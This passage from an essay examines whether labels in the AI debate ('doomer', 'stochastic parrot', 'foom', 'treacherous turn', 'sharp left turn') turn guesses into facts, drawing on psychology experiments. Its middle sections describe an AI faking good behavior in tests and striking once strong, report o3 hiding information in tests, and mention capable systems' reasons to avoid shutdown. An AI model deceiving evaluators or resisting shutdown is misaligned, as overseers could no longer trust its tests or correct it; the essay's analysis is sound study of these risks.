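Research on mental illness suggests that the wording of a label may have very little effect on how people judge a person. Many health professionals recommend "a person with epilepsy" over "an epileptic" because they think it reduces stigma. According to Williams, Foulser and Tillman (2022), in *Effects of Language on Social Essentialist Beliefs and Stigma about Mental Illness*, a 2009 study found more negative attitudes toward "epileptics", but a 2016 study failed to reproduce the result. Other findings that the recommended wording makes counselors and the public more tolerant of people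 with mental illnesses have also failed to replicate.

Williams and colleagues ran an experiment with 513 American adults. Participants read about characters who each had one of five disorders, described in wording such as "a person with depression", "a depressed person" or "a depressive". Three of the disorders were real, and the researchers invented the other two so that participants would have no existing opinions about them. Participants answered questions such as whether they would want to spend time with the character.

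For the real disorders, the average stigma score was 16.9 with the "person with" wording and 17.2 with the noun. The standard deviation, a measure of how widely scores spread around the average, was a little over 3, so the gap was about a tenth of a standard deviation. This means a randomly chosen reader of the noun would score higher than a randomly chosen reader of the "person with" wording about 53 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent if the wording had no effect. For the invented disorders, the averages were 16.5 and 17.3, a gap of about a quarter of a standard deviation. When the researchers analyzed each disorder separately, they detected a difference only for depression and one of the invented disorders.

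They also measured essentialism, the belief that members of a category share a deep, fixed nature that makes them what they are. In their abstract, they report that "person with" wording reduced essentialist beliefs about the real disorders compared with nouns. But their table gives a higher average for that wording (36.2) than for nouns (35.1), on questions where agreement seems to indicate more essentialism. Unless they reversed the scoring, this is the opposite of the effect they reported. They also excluded 391 people who did not finish or who failed attention checks, over two fifths of those who began. The experiment therefore provides modest support for a small effect on stigma and very poor support for an effect on essentialism.

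### Statements about a whole group

People also use "doomer" to generalize, as in "Doomers want to stop progress". Linguists call this kind of sentence a generic. It describes a category without a word like "all" or "most", so a few counterexamples rarely refute it.

To test the effect of generics, psychologists often use a picture book about imaginary people called Zarpies. Each page shows one Zarpie doing something odd. Some participants hear a generic, such as "Zarpies love to eat flowers", and others hear "This Zarpie loves to eat flowers". The researchers then ask, for example, whether a Zarpie's child would take after its Zarpie mother if somebody else raised it. *How generic language shapes the development of social thought* (Rhodes, Gelman and Leslie, 2025), a review of this research, reports that generics led both adults and children aged four to nine to give more essentialist answers,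 and that the difference lasted for at least several days. Participants in both conditions hear the noun "Zarpie", so the noun alone cannot explain the difference.

Rhodes and colleagues also argue that a generic's content may affect young children less than its generic form. In one experiment, some children heard that Zarpies have striped hair because they are *taught* to paint it. Those children still saw the group's features as more innate and inflexible than did children who heard the same explanation about one Zarpie at a time. Similarly, in studies of families, parents who used more generics about gender had children with more stereotyped ideas, even when the generics contradicted stereotypes, as in "Girls play football". This is only a correlation, and parents who think a lot about gender might pass on their ideas in other ways. The argument may not apply to adults, because the same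 review reports that they pay more attention than children to a generic's content. If it did apply, someone who defended doomers by writing "Doomers are perfectly cheerful people" would still be suggesting that doomers are a natural type.

Other psychologists doubt that generics have this effect by themselves. *Generics designate kinds but not always essences* (Noyes and Keil, 2019) found that generics increased essentialism only when they described biological properties. With neutral properties, people took the category to be a real kind but did not assume it had an essence. *There is no privileged link between kinds and essences early in development* (Noyes and Keil, 2020), a preregistered study of 240 American children aged four to nine, found that generics always led the children to think a group's shared properties were no accident. But the youngest children attributed the properties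 to upbringing, while the older ones attributed them to nature or upbringing depending on the type of property.

Expecting an AI catastrophe is a clearly cultural property. On this account, a reader who sees many sentences about what doomers believe might conclude that they picked up the belief from their friends, which is roughly what Sankar told Americans about AI researchers and effective altruism. She would not conclude that they were born with it. The social explanation makes the belief look less permanent than an inborn trait, but it still gives her a reason to ignore the arguments.

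The effect of a generic also depends on who says it. *Speaker knowledge modulates the effects of generic language on essentialist beliefs* (Stephenson, Moran and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments with 433 adults, in which the narrator either had lived in the Zarpies' town for a long time or had never been there. When the narrator knew the town, generics multiplied the odds of an essentialist answer by 2.2 in the first experiment and by 3 in the second. Multiplying the odds by 2.2 would raise a 30 percent share of essentialist answers to about 49 percent. When the narrator had never been to the town, generics had no detectable effect on adults' answers.

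This suggests that adults treat generic statements as testimony and consider whether the speaker would know. An anonymous insult about doomers may therefore persuade few people. A technology executive who talks about "our researchers" sounds as if he has met them, so his generalizations may persuade more people, whether or not they are accurate.

### Does calling a claim a "conspiracy theory" make people doubt it?

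Psychologists have also studied dismissive labels such as "conspiracy theory." Politicians use the term to brush off accusations, and many scholars had written that it discredits a claim regardless of the evidence. Wood (2016), in *Some Dare Call It Conspiracy*, pointed out that nobody had tested whether the label makes people believe a claim any less.

He first asked 150 Americans how likely various claims were to be true. Some were speculative, such as the claim that the government carries out terrorist attacks on its own soil, and others described real events, such as the government's mind-control experiments on its own citizens. About half the participants saw the claims called "ideas", and the rest saw them called "conspiracy theories". In a second experiment, 802 Americans read a fake news article about an invented Canadian scandal. The headline referred to either "Corruption Allegations"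 or "Conspiracy Theories", and the rest of the article was identical.

| What people judged | Average with neutral wording | Average with "conspiracy theory" | Scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speculative claims | 2.46 | 2.46 | 1 to 5 |
| Real historical events | 3.23 | 3.34 | 1 to 5 |
| The invented scandal | 4.89 | 4.81 | 1 to 7 |

None of these differences was statistically significant, and for the historical events the claims scored slightly higher *with* the label. Psychologists often measure the size of an effect by dividing the difference between two averages by the standard deviation. For the invented scandal, this gives

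*d* = (4.89 − 4.81) / 1.09 ≈ 0.07

An effect that small would be hard to detect. By a common rule of thumb, an experiment needs about 16/*d*² people in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting an effect of size *d*. Wood had about 400 in each group, enough to detect an effect of 0.2, but he would have needed more than 3,000 in each to detect one of 0.07. He could not rule out a slight effect, but his margin of error makes a drop of more than about a quarter of a point on the seven-point scale unlikely.

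Douglas, van Prooijen and Sutton (2021), in *Is the label "conspiracy theory" a cause or a consequence of disbelief*, repeated the first experiment with 170 Americans and added questions, such as whether other people would ridicule the claim. One of the 14 comparisons showed a significant difference, about as many as chance alone might produce. The difference disappeared when they left out 43 participants who had misremembered the wording, 42 of whom had read about "ideas" but recalled reading about "conspiracy theories". People can evidently supply a familiar label themselves, and some people who hear that a researcher expects AI to kill everyone may well think "doomer" before anyone says it.

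Douglas and colleagues then tested whether disbelief leads people to use the label. Among 199 students at a British university, those who believed a set of claims less were more likely to call them conspiracy theories, though the correlations were weak (−0.17 and −0.22). Two more experiments, with 150 and 151 Americans, paired more plausible claims with less plausible ones. In one pair, both claims said that the Malaysian government was hiding what had happened to flight MH370, but one said that North Korea had hijacked the plane and the other that a black hole had swallowed it. Participants were more willing to call the less plausible claims conspiracy theories, and to call anyone who believed them a conspiracy theorist.

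The researchers concluded that the label "conspiracy theory" is more likely a consequence of disbelief than a cause. The experiments with paired claims are not ideal evidence for this, because they varied the claims and not the participants' opinions of the same claim. A secret about a black hole may just be a more typical conspiracy theory. But the students' answers also support the conclusion. If the same is true of "stochastic parrot", its popularity mainly shows how many people already doubted language models, and an audience that knows this may discount it as a skeptic's phrase.

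Harsher wording did reduce belief in a conspiracy theory. Researchers asked 1,000 American adults to rate one of three statements about whether Lee Harvey Oswald acted alone in killing President Kennedy. On a scale from 0 to 10, average belief that others were involved was 6.25 after a neutral statement and 6.22 after one that called the "conspiracy theory" justified. It was 4.78, about half a standard deviation lower, after a statement that called it an unjustified belief and "just another conspiracy theory". This difference was far larger than any Wood found.

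But besides applying a label, this statement told people that the belief was unjustified. The scoring may also explain some of the drop, because survey respondents tend to agree with whatever they read. Agreeing with the dismissive statement counted as disbelief, while agreeing with either of the others counted as belief. Here, people leaned toward agreeing with the neutral statement and also, at 5.22 out of 10, with its dismissive opposite.

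Some dismissive labels have a stronger effect than "conspiracy theory" seems to have. Douglas and colleagues mention that the label "fake news" immediately affects how true people think a story is, so a result for one label may not apply to another.

Wood suggested that the label "conspiracy theory" might do more damage to people than to ideas, since films and novels often make conspiracies exciting but portray the people who believe in them as paranoid. His experiments did not measure what participants thought of the believers. In French experiments described by Douglas and colleagues, people who had to write in support of conspiracy theories were more afraid of social exclusion than people who had to criticize them. Both groups' instructions used the phrase "conspiracy theories", so the fear may have come from the ideas and not the label. Still, a label could make people reluctant to express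 their beliefs without changing those beliefs. An AI researcher who puts the risk of extinction at 10 percent might keep quiet to avoid being called a doomer, and an anonymous survey of beliefs would not detect this reluctance.

### From carrots and conspiracies to doomers and parrots

None of these experiments used the words "doomer" or "stochastic parrot", so applying their results to either label is partly a guess. The case for applying them to "doomer" is stronger, because it is a noun for a person and people often use it in generics. Its effect is probably largest on readers who know nothing else about the person. Participants in the Zarpie experiments had little other information, and in the mental illness experiment the noun mattered more for the invented disorders. Someone who has read Alexander's essay knows his estimate and his reasons, and has less need to guess his views from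 a label.

Rhodes and colleagues also expect generics to encourage essentialism when a group has a simple name, such as "boys", but not when it has a long description, such as "hazel-eyed Brooklyn boys". By that reasoning, Ruby's alternative, "people who assign 80+% to doom", is less likely to encourage essentialism than "doomers", partly because it is clumsier.

"Stochastic parrot" describes a machine, and the same psychologists predict that generics about manufactured objects such as hammers will not produce essentialism. People may not think of a chatbot as they think of a hammer, though, since they hold conversations with it. Even without essentialism, "stochastic parrot" could still lead to the error at issue, which only requires people to treat language models as a kind whose members share the same limits. The weaker effect that Noyes and Keil found for neutral properties would be enough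 for that. Someone who hears "Language models are stochastic parrots" may expect the next model to fail too, as Bender and Koller did, whereas "GPT-2 failed at this sum" is only about one model.

The experiments on "conspiracy theory" are a weaker guide to the effects of "stochastic parrot". "Conspiracy theory" puts a claim in a category, whereas "parrot" also gives people a picture of how the machine works, which they could use to guess what it can do. Wood's results provide little evidence about whether people do this. The Kennedy experiment is closer to a sentence such as "It's just a stochastic parrot", but it cannot separate the effect of the name from the effect of the dismissal around it.

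Most of these experiments also measured what people thought soon after reading the words. But reification may appear only later, when someone sees contrary evidence and keeps the label anyway. Wood suggested that a label might have little immediate effect but affect how people later interpret evidence, and thought this worth testing over a longer period.

A direct test would be fairly simple. Researchers could show two groups the same record of a language model's successes and failures, but call the model a stochastic parrot to only one group. They could then tell both groups that the model had solved a new kind of problem and compare how much each group raised its expectations. To test "doomer", both groups would read the same forecast with the same reasons, then learn that the forecaster had lowered her estimate from 30 percent to 3 percent. The researchers would ask one group whether she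 was still a doomer, and the other whether she was still someone who expected the worst. To detect an effect as small as a tenth of a standard deviation, they would need about 1,600 people in each group.

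## Do the skeptics' labels and the risk-side names have the same fault?

"Foom", "treacherous turn" and "sharp left turn" could mislead readers in much the same way as "stochastic parrot". Each sounds like the name of something people have studied but refers to something that has never happened. That alone doesn't make the names reifications, since a person can name a possible event while remaining unsure whether it will happen. The people who introduced these names were unsure to different degrees, and later users often left out the doubts.

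### Foom

"Foom" imitates the sound of something taking off. One of its earliest known uses is in the title of *AI Go Foom* (Hanson, 2008), a blog post in which the economist Robin Hanson, a skeptic, summarized Yudkowsky's view so that the two could argue about it. In his summary, a machine that works on improving itself gets better at the work as it gets smarter, so a single computer might go within days from less intelligent than a human to intelligent enough to take over the world. According to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, Hanson himself expected gradual change, like the Agricultural or Industrial Revolution.

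Yudkowsky replied that progress would be either flat or "FOOM", depending on whether the AI was above a certain threshold. A simple model shows where such a threshold could come from. Suppose that each unit of improvement to an AI lets it make *r* further units. One initial unit then leads to a total of

1 + *r* + *r*² + *r*³ + … = 1 / (1 − *r*), if *r* is less than 1

With *r* at 0.5, the total is 2 and progress stops there. With *r* at 1 or more, the sum has no limit.

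Yudkowsky also expected the foom to be "local", with one project leaping ahead of everyone else. He cared less about the exact speed, and told Hanson that a foom lasting two years would still support his argument. Hanson pointed out that if people noticed the AI after one year, they would have another year to destroy it. Yudkowsky answered that keeping a project secure for two years is difficult but not unheard of.

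Some kind of feedback loop now exists. Business Standard's *Recursive self-improvement explained* (2026) reports that by May 2026 Claude was writing more than 80 percent of the code added to Anthropic's production systems, but that no AI can yet build its own successor without a lot of human help. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that the company's agents completed 46 percent of two-to-four-hour research tasks on their own in October, up from 23 percent in March. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes* (2026) notes that some of that rise may come from changes in which tasks researchers hand over. People still supply most of the main ideas. The researchers who did the initial training of GPT-6 Astra credited people with all of them. For GPT-6.2 Astra, some said they had developed ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding assistant.

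The futurist Ramez Naam doubts that this amounts to a runaway process. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026), he estimates that the loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger just to sustain itself. If "strength" means *r*, then *r* is now between 0.1 and 0.2, and an initial improvement would grow by only 11 to 25 percent before petering out. Naam adds that he could be wrong, because forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI progress.

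The main question is whether *r* will stay low. If agents did half the work of research instantly and people did the other half at their old pace, research would go twice as fast. If agents did 90 percent, it would go ten times as fast, and at 99 percent a hundred times. A modest speedup today is therefore consistent with an enormous one later, if agents can take over the work they now do worst, and equally consistent with people still doing the last 10 percent for decades. The evidence from 2026 supports the loop and counts against the claim that it is already running away, but it is a poor guide to what happens when people are no longer needed.

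### Treacherous turn

The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the name "treacherous turn" in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, in a passage that appears in *Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines*. He imagines a period in which driverless cars crash less often and military robots aim better as they get smarter, so people conclude that smarter AI is safer. Researchers then test a more general AI in a sealed-off environment, see only good behavior and let it out. The AI cooperates while it is weak and strikes "without warning or provocation" once it is strong enough.

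Patient deception is only one way this could happen. Bostrom also imagines an AI that malfunctions in a reassuring way and accepts being shut down, which leads its engineers to trust the next system, which has similar goals. Another AI might not pretend at first. Its goal is to make the project's sponsor happy, and it does so in ordinary ways until it is intelligent enough to think of putting electrodes in his brain.

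In *Bostrom on Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher John Danaher describes the treacherous turn as a way to defend the case for doom against the obvious criticism that developers would notice a dangerous AI when they tested it. A skeptic has reason to be wary of this reply, because using a hypothesis to dismiss evidence is a common sign of reification. Whether it is a sign of reification here depends on how much evidence the speaker dismisses.

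Suppose developers think there is a 60 percent chance that a new system is safe, a 30 percent chance that it is dangerous in ways that tests would expose, and a 10 percent chance that it is dangerous and can fake good behavior perfectly. If it passes every test, then

P(safe | passes) = 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.1) ≈ 0.86

Good behavior on the tests raises the chance that the AI is safe from 60 to 86 percent. It also raises the chance that the AI is faking from 10 to about 14 percent, and further tests of the same sort won't reduce that. Bostrom is right that good behavior cannot rule out a treacherous turn, but the tests were still good news. Someone who says that good behavior means nothing, because a treacherous AI would behave well too, has replaced the 10 percent with near certainty without saying so.

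Nobody has seen an AI turn on people after gaining the power to defeat them, but researchers have seen weaker systems deceive people in tests. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, reported that OpenAI's o3 model took covert actions, such as hiding relevant information, in 13 percent of test cases. Further training cut this to 0.4 percent, but it also made the model more likely to recognize that it was in a test, which may account for part of the improvement. These results make the motive for a treacherous turn more plausible. They also count a little against the claim that it would come "without warning", because clumsy deception by weaker systems is itself a warning.

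### Sharp left turn

Nate Soares of MIRI introduced "sharp left turn" in 2022. In *A central AI alignment problem*, he guessed that at some point an AI's abilities will start to work far outside the situations it was trained in, well enough for it to master fields such as physics and bioengineering. He expects its alignment to fail at the same moment. His main analogy is human evolution. Natural selection favored apes that left many descendants, and this gave them hunger and sexual desire. When humans became intelligent enough to understand reproduction, they did not adopt it as their goal, and they invented condoms.

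Soares also proposed a mechanism, in which many kinds of training teach the same lessons about how to think accurately. These lessons reinforce one another, so a system that learns some of them tends to learn the rest. Nothing comparable moves its goals toward what people want. A capable system also has reasons to avoid shutdown, whatever its goals are, and those reasons make it harder to train the system to accept shutdown. Soares says that none of this requires the AI to improve itself, so a sharp left turn could happen without a foom.

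The events of 2025 and 2026 are only indirect evidence about his conjecture. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson cites Moshkovitz as saying that the proof of the Unique Games Conjecture OpenAI released in October 2026 uses a completely new construction. This suggests that abilities can extend well beyond the training examples. But OpenAI's research agents succeeded at 79 percent of tasks monitoring training runs and only 25 percent of tasks writing code to serve models to users. If accurate thinking were a single thing that systems slide into, their abilities should eventually become less uneven. Either current models haven't slid far enough or Soares's picture of intelligence is wrong, and the success rates don't show which.

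### Five names and four questions

The table applies the four questions to the popular senses of the skeptics' labels and to the risk-side names.

| Name | What must be true for it to apply? | What does it presuppose beyond that? | What would make users withdraw it? | Does the argument work without it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stochastic parrot | The system produces likely continuations of text | Surface patterns explain everything it does | Success where familiar patterns don't help, though many users set no test | Only for weaker claims, such as that models often rely on shallow cues |
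| Doomer | The person thinks AI may or will cause a catastrophe | The belief is a trait, or comes from a creed | The person changing their mind, if anyone notices | Only if the critic answers the forecast |
| Foom | One AI project improves its system fast enough to leave everyone behind | The loop can sustain itself; for some users, humanity loses | Slow, widely shared progress even after AI does most AI research | Yes, as an argument about returns to research |
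| Treacherous turn | An AI behaves well while weak and attacks once strong | Earlier systems give no useful warning | A reliable way to read an AI's goals | Yes, with a probability attached |
| Sharp left turn | Abilities extend far beyond training and alignment does not | This happens suddenly, at one point | A good theory of intelligence, or great ability without a turn | Yes, as a conjecture |

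The risk-side names do worst in the second column of answers. *What if AI doesn't quite go FOOM?*, a LessWrong post, refers to "the first FOOM-capable AI" and lists the ways in which AI "could fail to FOOM", as if foom were the normal course of events, even though the post was meant to make room for doubt. The word's meaning has also widened. In *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2*, an essay attacking the idea, foom includes dismantling humanity, which is a claim about an AI's goals and not about how fast it improves. Skeptics can be careless with the word too. One LessWrong user gave foom a probability of 0.001, then admitted when pressed to having no clear idea which events that covered.

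Soares gives the clearest example of a conjecture later stated as fact. In his original post he wrote that there would probably be "some sort of" sharp left turn. At the start of his next post he refers to "the sharp left turn that comes when your system slides" toward general intelligence and "the fact that" alignment doesn't generalize with it. This may be ordinary shorthand, because he had already explained his doubts and linked back to them, but someone who starts with the later post will still read a guess as a fact.

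The question about withdrawal is harder to answer fairly. Soares anticipated the complaint that nothing could prove him wrong. He replied that he was naming in advance some results he would not count against his view, such as a language model learning to answer moral questions well. This is reasonable, because a system trained to give good answers would do so whether or not its alignment would last. He also admitted that his view has the "inconvenient property" that skeptics are likely to stay skeptical until it is too late. But his account of what *would* change his mind is too vague for anyone to use to show that he was wrong. It includes systems passing certain thresholds of ability without a turn, and he hopes to recognize those thresholds when he sees them.

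Bender goes further and says that no finding could disprove the parrot metaphor. But researchers did find and run a fair test of the popular parrot claim, and the test, which involved translating two sentences into digits, was safe. The decisive test of a treacherous turn is dangerous because it requires giving an AI enough power to win. People who use the name aren't to blame for the lack of a safe test, but they can't treat that lack as support either.

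### Three sentences without their names

Removing a name works best on a sentence that uses the name in place of an argument. These three sentences are invented, but people on each side say similar things.

A skeptic might say, "We needn't prepare for AI that does scientific research, because language models are stochastic parrots." If "stochastic parrot" means that a model produces likely continuations of text, the reason is true but the conclusion doesn't follow, since a correct next step in a proof can be a likely continuation. If it means that surface patterns explain everything a model does, the reason supports the conclusion better but is false. To defend the conclusion, the skeptic would have to name a part of research that these systems can't do and show why more training or better tools won't change that.

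Suppose someone says, "You can ignore her report on the laboratory's security, because she's a doomer." Without the label, the claim is "You can ignore her report on the laboratory's security, because she thinks there is a 30 percent chance that AI will kill everyone." The reason may well be true, but it has almost nothing to do with the conclusion. Her fears might have led her to read harmless log files as signs of a break-in, but a critic would have to find where in the report she did so. The critic could also argue that 30 percent is far too high, but that wouldn't address the report.

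The claim "Today's safety tests tell us nothing, because the results won't survive the sharp left turn" can be rewritten as "Today's safety tests may tell us less than we hope, because an AI's abilities might come to work far outside its training while its good behavior does not." The second version removes the "nothing" and the certainty that there will be a turn. The remaining worry is coherent, but it needs evidence that good behavior breaks down more easily than ability in unfamiliar situations, and a reason to think the breakdown would be too sudden for tests on intermediate systems to reveal it. The story about apes and condoms offers some support for the first and not much for the second.

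When writers use these names carefully, a plain description can replace the name without changing the claim. If Bender writes that people find meaning in the output of a stochastic parrot, she can say instead that people find meaning in text nobody meant. Soares's original conjecture can also be stated without its name, because he spelled it out before he named it.

### What a name is good for

A conjecture with a name is easier to attack. Once Hanson had a short title for Yudkowsky's view, he could compare it with history, and he argued that it predicted a much bigger jump in growth from the arrival of humans than from farming or industry, whereas the three jumps looked about equal. Yudkowsky said that Hanson was reading too much into him. Hanson answered that if Yudkowsky couldn't connect his abstractions to the historical record, he would need other data.

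Later participants found a sharper test. People who expect a slow takeoff, including Paul Christiano, predict that world output will double over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Doubling in four years takes growth of about 19 percent a year, so anyone can check this against economic statistics. Yudkowsky objected that the alternative to this prediction was not his view. He expected growth to stay at about 5 percent until everyone suddenly died. The exchange showed that his version is much harder to test, because it is consistent with normal statistics right up to the end. People have also gone back to score the original debate, as in *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*.

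Something similar happened to "sharp left turn". *Sharp Left Turn*, Multicore's glossary entry on the Alignment Forum, a site for technical work on AI safety, calls it a "scenario" and lists posts that refine or dispute it. In one, Victoria Krakovna and colleagues break the idea into separate claims. Another, by Ethan Perez and Neel Nanda, argues that people may be able to see such turns coming. *"Sharp Left Turn" discourse*, by the physicist Steven Byrnes, also presents the opposite case, that alignment generalizes *farther* than capabilities. Byrnes traces part of the disagreement to how much each side expects people to supervise an AI, and ends up mostly pessimistic. In the same glossary, plex's *Treacherous Turn* defines a treacherous turn as a "hypothetical event".

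Skeptics can claim the same benefit for "stochastic parrot", which Zimmerman and colleagues tested as a hypothesis and Manheim separated into seven versions. Turner, whose complaint about suggestive names covers much of his own field, accepts in *Dreams of AI alignment* that some of the field's terms have real benefits, but says they still distort people's thinking. He wants researchers to replace them with long descriptions, at least in private. That seems about right, because few people would take part in a public debate that used phrases like "artifact equilibrated under policy update operations".

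Some people on the risk side object to the word "foom". A writer on the Effective Altruism Forum complained that it is a pet name, and that talking this way about the end of the world makes the warning easy to dismiss. A LessWrong post, *Language and my frustration continue in our RSI*, calls the word fun but silly and suggests "sudden capabilities increase" instead. It argues that campaigners who want the world to stop building AGI will already sound strange enough. A commenter on the forum replied that many silly names have succeeded, including "Brexit", "YIMBY" and "junk bonds".

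The commenter's examples show that a silly name needn't be fatal, though nobody in the exchange had evidence about "foom" itself. The complaint is also about persuasion rather than reification. People can evidently turn even a sound effect into jargon, though a silly word might seem less prone to reification than a scientific-sounding one. The LessWrong post expands FOOM as "Fast Onset of Overwhelming Mastery", and a reader of the wiki page on *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* assumed it was an acronym and asked what the letters stood for.

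### Is the comparison a false balance?

A skeptic might object that "stochastic parrot" describes machines anyone can examine, while the risk-side names describe events that exist only in essays. On this view, comparing them makes speculation seem more credible than it is. Hanson offers the most useful version of this worry. He thought people overestimate the chance of dramatic stories, and that too much attention to AI risk would distract from other problems, though he still approved of somebody working on it.

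He is right about drama, and that is a good reason to ask for a probability whenever somebody uses one of these names. But people can examine language models, which makes it worse to keep repeating a claim about them that has failed. Skeptics also speculate about the future. Someone who says that a parrot will never do science is making a forecast, but the name makes it look like a description of the present.

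People who fear AI could reply that Bostrom and Soares offered theories with mechanisms and reasons, while "doomer" is mostly an insult and "stochastic parrot" is a figure of speech. On this view, treating the labels like the theories would reward mockery. They might add that being wrong about a foom could kill everyone, which is far worse than losing an argument about parrots.

The point about theories has some force, and it explains why the risk-side names do better in the last column of the table. It is less fair to Bender, who had a theory of meaning, illustrated with a thought experiment about an octopus, before she used the parrot label. Describing a mechanism is also not evidence that it operates, and the detail in Bostrom's story makes it more vivid but not more likely. High stakes are a reason to investigate a conjecture and perhaps to take precautions, but they don't show that what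 might happen will happen. Soares rejects the argument that people should work on the problem even if the probability is tiny. He thinks the probability is very large, and he needs good reasons for that estimate.

Both sides make the mistake of treating a hypothesis as a fact. It occurs in the popular use of "stochastic parrot", in talk of "FOOM-capable" systems, and in Soares's use of "the fact that". The strong parrot hypothesis has since failed, so its users should give it up or retreat to a weaker claim. But the three risk-side conjectures remain open, and their users need only state them as conditionals and say how likely they think the condition is. "Treacherous turn" seems the least affected of the three, because its central claim is already conditional and its supporters classify it as a hypothetical event.

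Unlike the labels in this group, "doomer" reifies an identity. Neither an experiment on a machine nor a catastrophe could show whether the word is fair. Its closest risk-side equivalent would be a name for people who doubt the danger, rather than for the danger itself.

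## Is the charge of reification applied evenly to both sides?

People on both sides of the AI debate have treated guesses as facts, but they mostly notice when an opponent does it. That alone does not make them unfair. Critics apply the charge of reification unevenly when they demand more of their opponents than of their allies. If one side makes thirty careless statements and the other makes ten, a critic who objects to half of each will complain fifteen times about one side and five times about the other while holding both to the same standard.

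In a 2014 essay, Scott Alexander used the name "isolated demand for rigor" for the fault of applying a strict standard only to claims one dislikes. For example, someone may refuse to discuss whether a machine is intelligent without an exact definition of intelligence, but call a colleague intelligent without one.

The sociologist David Bloor proposed a related rule in *Knowledge and Social Imagery* (1976) for scholars who study why people believe things. His symmetry principle requires them to explain true and false beliefs by the same types of cause. A historian who attributes belief in a failed theory to its supporters' careers or religion can't simply attribute belief in a successful theory to the evidence. Bloor's critics reply that evidence is sometimes the main reason people believe something. But his rule is a useful check when nobody yet knows which belief is true, as with forecasts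 of an AI catastrophe.

Prospect's *We’re all going to die, but not from AI*, a skeptical essay from 2026, shows why the check is needed. According to the essay, the AI industry has spent years grooming the public to believe its warnings, using old stories about intelligent machines, and now seems to believe its own myth. That may be true, but skeptics also have careers, friends and favorite stories, including the one in which AI researchers overpromise and disappoint everyone. Such stories could explain people's calm as well as their fear, but they can't establish whether the fear is justified.

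A reader can check in three ways whether a critic is using the charge of reification just to attack opponents. The first is to swap the sides and ask whether the critic would still accept the argument. The second is to remove the disputed label and see whether the critic still has something to say about the claim. The third is to look for a case where the critic made the same complaint about an ally.

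### Pinker, Alexander and the "quantity of power"

In September 2026 Alexander challenged Steven Pinker on social media to a public debate about AI, saying that Pinker had done enough "calling us paranoid and preposterous". Pinker declined in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander* (2026), arguing that debates with an audience vote reward clever insults, and offered written arguments instead.

Pinker in effect accused people who predict doom of reification, without using the word. He wrote that they treat intelligence as "a quantity of power", which they extrapolate from animals to dull humans, smart humans, AI and finally an omniscient superintelligence. He thinks that any intelligent system is a mechanism that is good at some problems and bad at others, and that it can know only what observation and experiment have revealed.

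Gould had made nearly the same complaint about *g*, the general factor in human test scores, and Pinker has defended *g*. Alexander pointed this out in his answer to the letter, where he asked whether his own view required "reifying intelligence as a specific mysterious fluid" and replied that Pinker had "ably written" about how all intellectual abilities are correlated in humans.

Pinker could consistently accept *g* and reject a single scale of intelligence that runs across species and machines, because *g* describes differences among people. People with large vocabularies tend to be good at puzzles, but we can't infer anything from that about a chess program, which can beat every human at chess but can't do a crossword. In *pinker on alignment and intelligence*, Hanania suggests that many people have missed this, and that years of defending *g* against "ridiculous objections" may have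 primed them to believe in the single scale. Hanania regards *g* as sound, so he is warning about what people on his own side of the older argument over *g* may have inferred from it.

Alexander noticed this gap and tried to address it with evidence. He cited studies that found general factors in rats, primates and birds, and work comparing animal species with one another. He also argued that the same AI systems are best at translating, writing sonnets and forecasting politics, often without special training in those skills. If he is right, the argument no longer depends on the comparison with *g*, and the question becomes what a general factor in AI scores would show.

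### Does one factor mean one thing?

Alexander says that Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto found that a single factor explains about 80 percent of the variance (how widely scores differ) in an AI's scores "on any benchmark", from grammar to software engineering. Percentages like this are usually averages over a set of tests, and the percentage for an individual test can be much higher or lower.

*g, a Statistical Myth* (2007), an essay by the statistician Cosma Shalizi, contains a good illustration. Shalizi had a computer choose the correlations among five imaginary tests at random, requiring only that all of them be positive. He then generated scores for 1,000 imaginary people and extracted the single factor that best accounted for them. Its correlations with the five tests were 0.782, 0.279, 0.814, 0.998 and 0.668. The square of each number is the share of that test's variance that the factor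 describes, so the average share is

(0.782² + 0.279² + 0.814² + 0.998² + 0.668²) / 5 ≈ 0.56

The factor describes 56 percent of the variance overall but only 8 percent of the variance in the test with the correlation of 0.279. When Shalizi dropped that test, the overall share rose to 68 percent, so the figure depends partly on which tests people include.

Shalizi argues that whenever all the tests in a set correlate positively, a general factor has to appear, as a matter of algebra. Over a thousand random sets of five tests, with no ability behind the scores, this factor described 47 percent of the variance on average. He also describes how to make 2,766 independent abilities look like a single factor, using a version of Thomson's old argument.

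Eighty percent is well above 47, so AI scores are probably tied together more closely than Shalizi's random ones. But the percentage also depends on which models researchers compare. Suppose a score is the sum of a general part, with variance *V*₁, and a part peculiar to the test, with variance *V*₂. The general factor then describes a share of

*V*₁ / (*V*₁ + *V*₂)

Among models of similar size, both variances might be 1, so *V*₁ makes up 50 percent of the total. If researchers add much smaller and much larger models, *V*₁ might rise to 4 while *V*₂ stays at 1, which raises the share to 80 percent even though the original models haven't changed. A comparison from GPT-2 to GPT-6 covers a very wide range, so we should expect a large general factor regardless of how the models work internally.

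Alexander had answered a similar objection years earlier on his old blog, Slate Star Codex, after a reader compared *g* to the "hit points" that measure health in a game. He replied that hospitals use something very like hit points. The Glasgow Coma Scale adds up points for how well a patient can open their eyes, speak and move, and runs from 15 down to 3. In one intensive care unit, about 10 percent of patients with a score of 11 died, compared with about 66 percent of those with a score of 3. Alexander imagined scientists discovering that a single chemical, "comaleukin", causes every coma, and then imagined instead that failing hearts, brains and livers each contribute. The death rates would be the same either way. He concluded that whether such a score is "real" is a question for mystics, and quoted the occultist Aleister Crowley's warning to students against "attributing objective reality"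 to things that merely get results.

This is a good defense of using a summary, and it is the opposite of reification. In the comments, readers pointed out that the defense doesn't cover decisions that depend on what causes the coma. If comaleukin existed, doctors could help every patient by filtering it from the blood, but if it didn't, they would have to treat the heart, the brain or the liver.

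Forecasts about AI have the same limit. A single score may predict how an existing model will do on another test of the usual kind, regardless of what produces the score. But predicting how a future model will do at tasks the tests don't cover, such as running a laboratory or outwitting a government, requires a view about what produces the scores and whether it will keep working.

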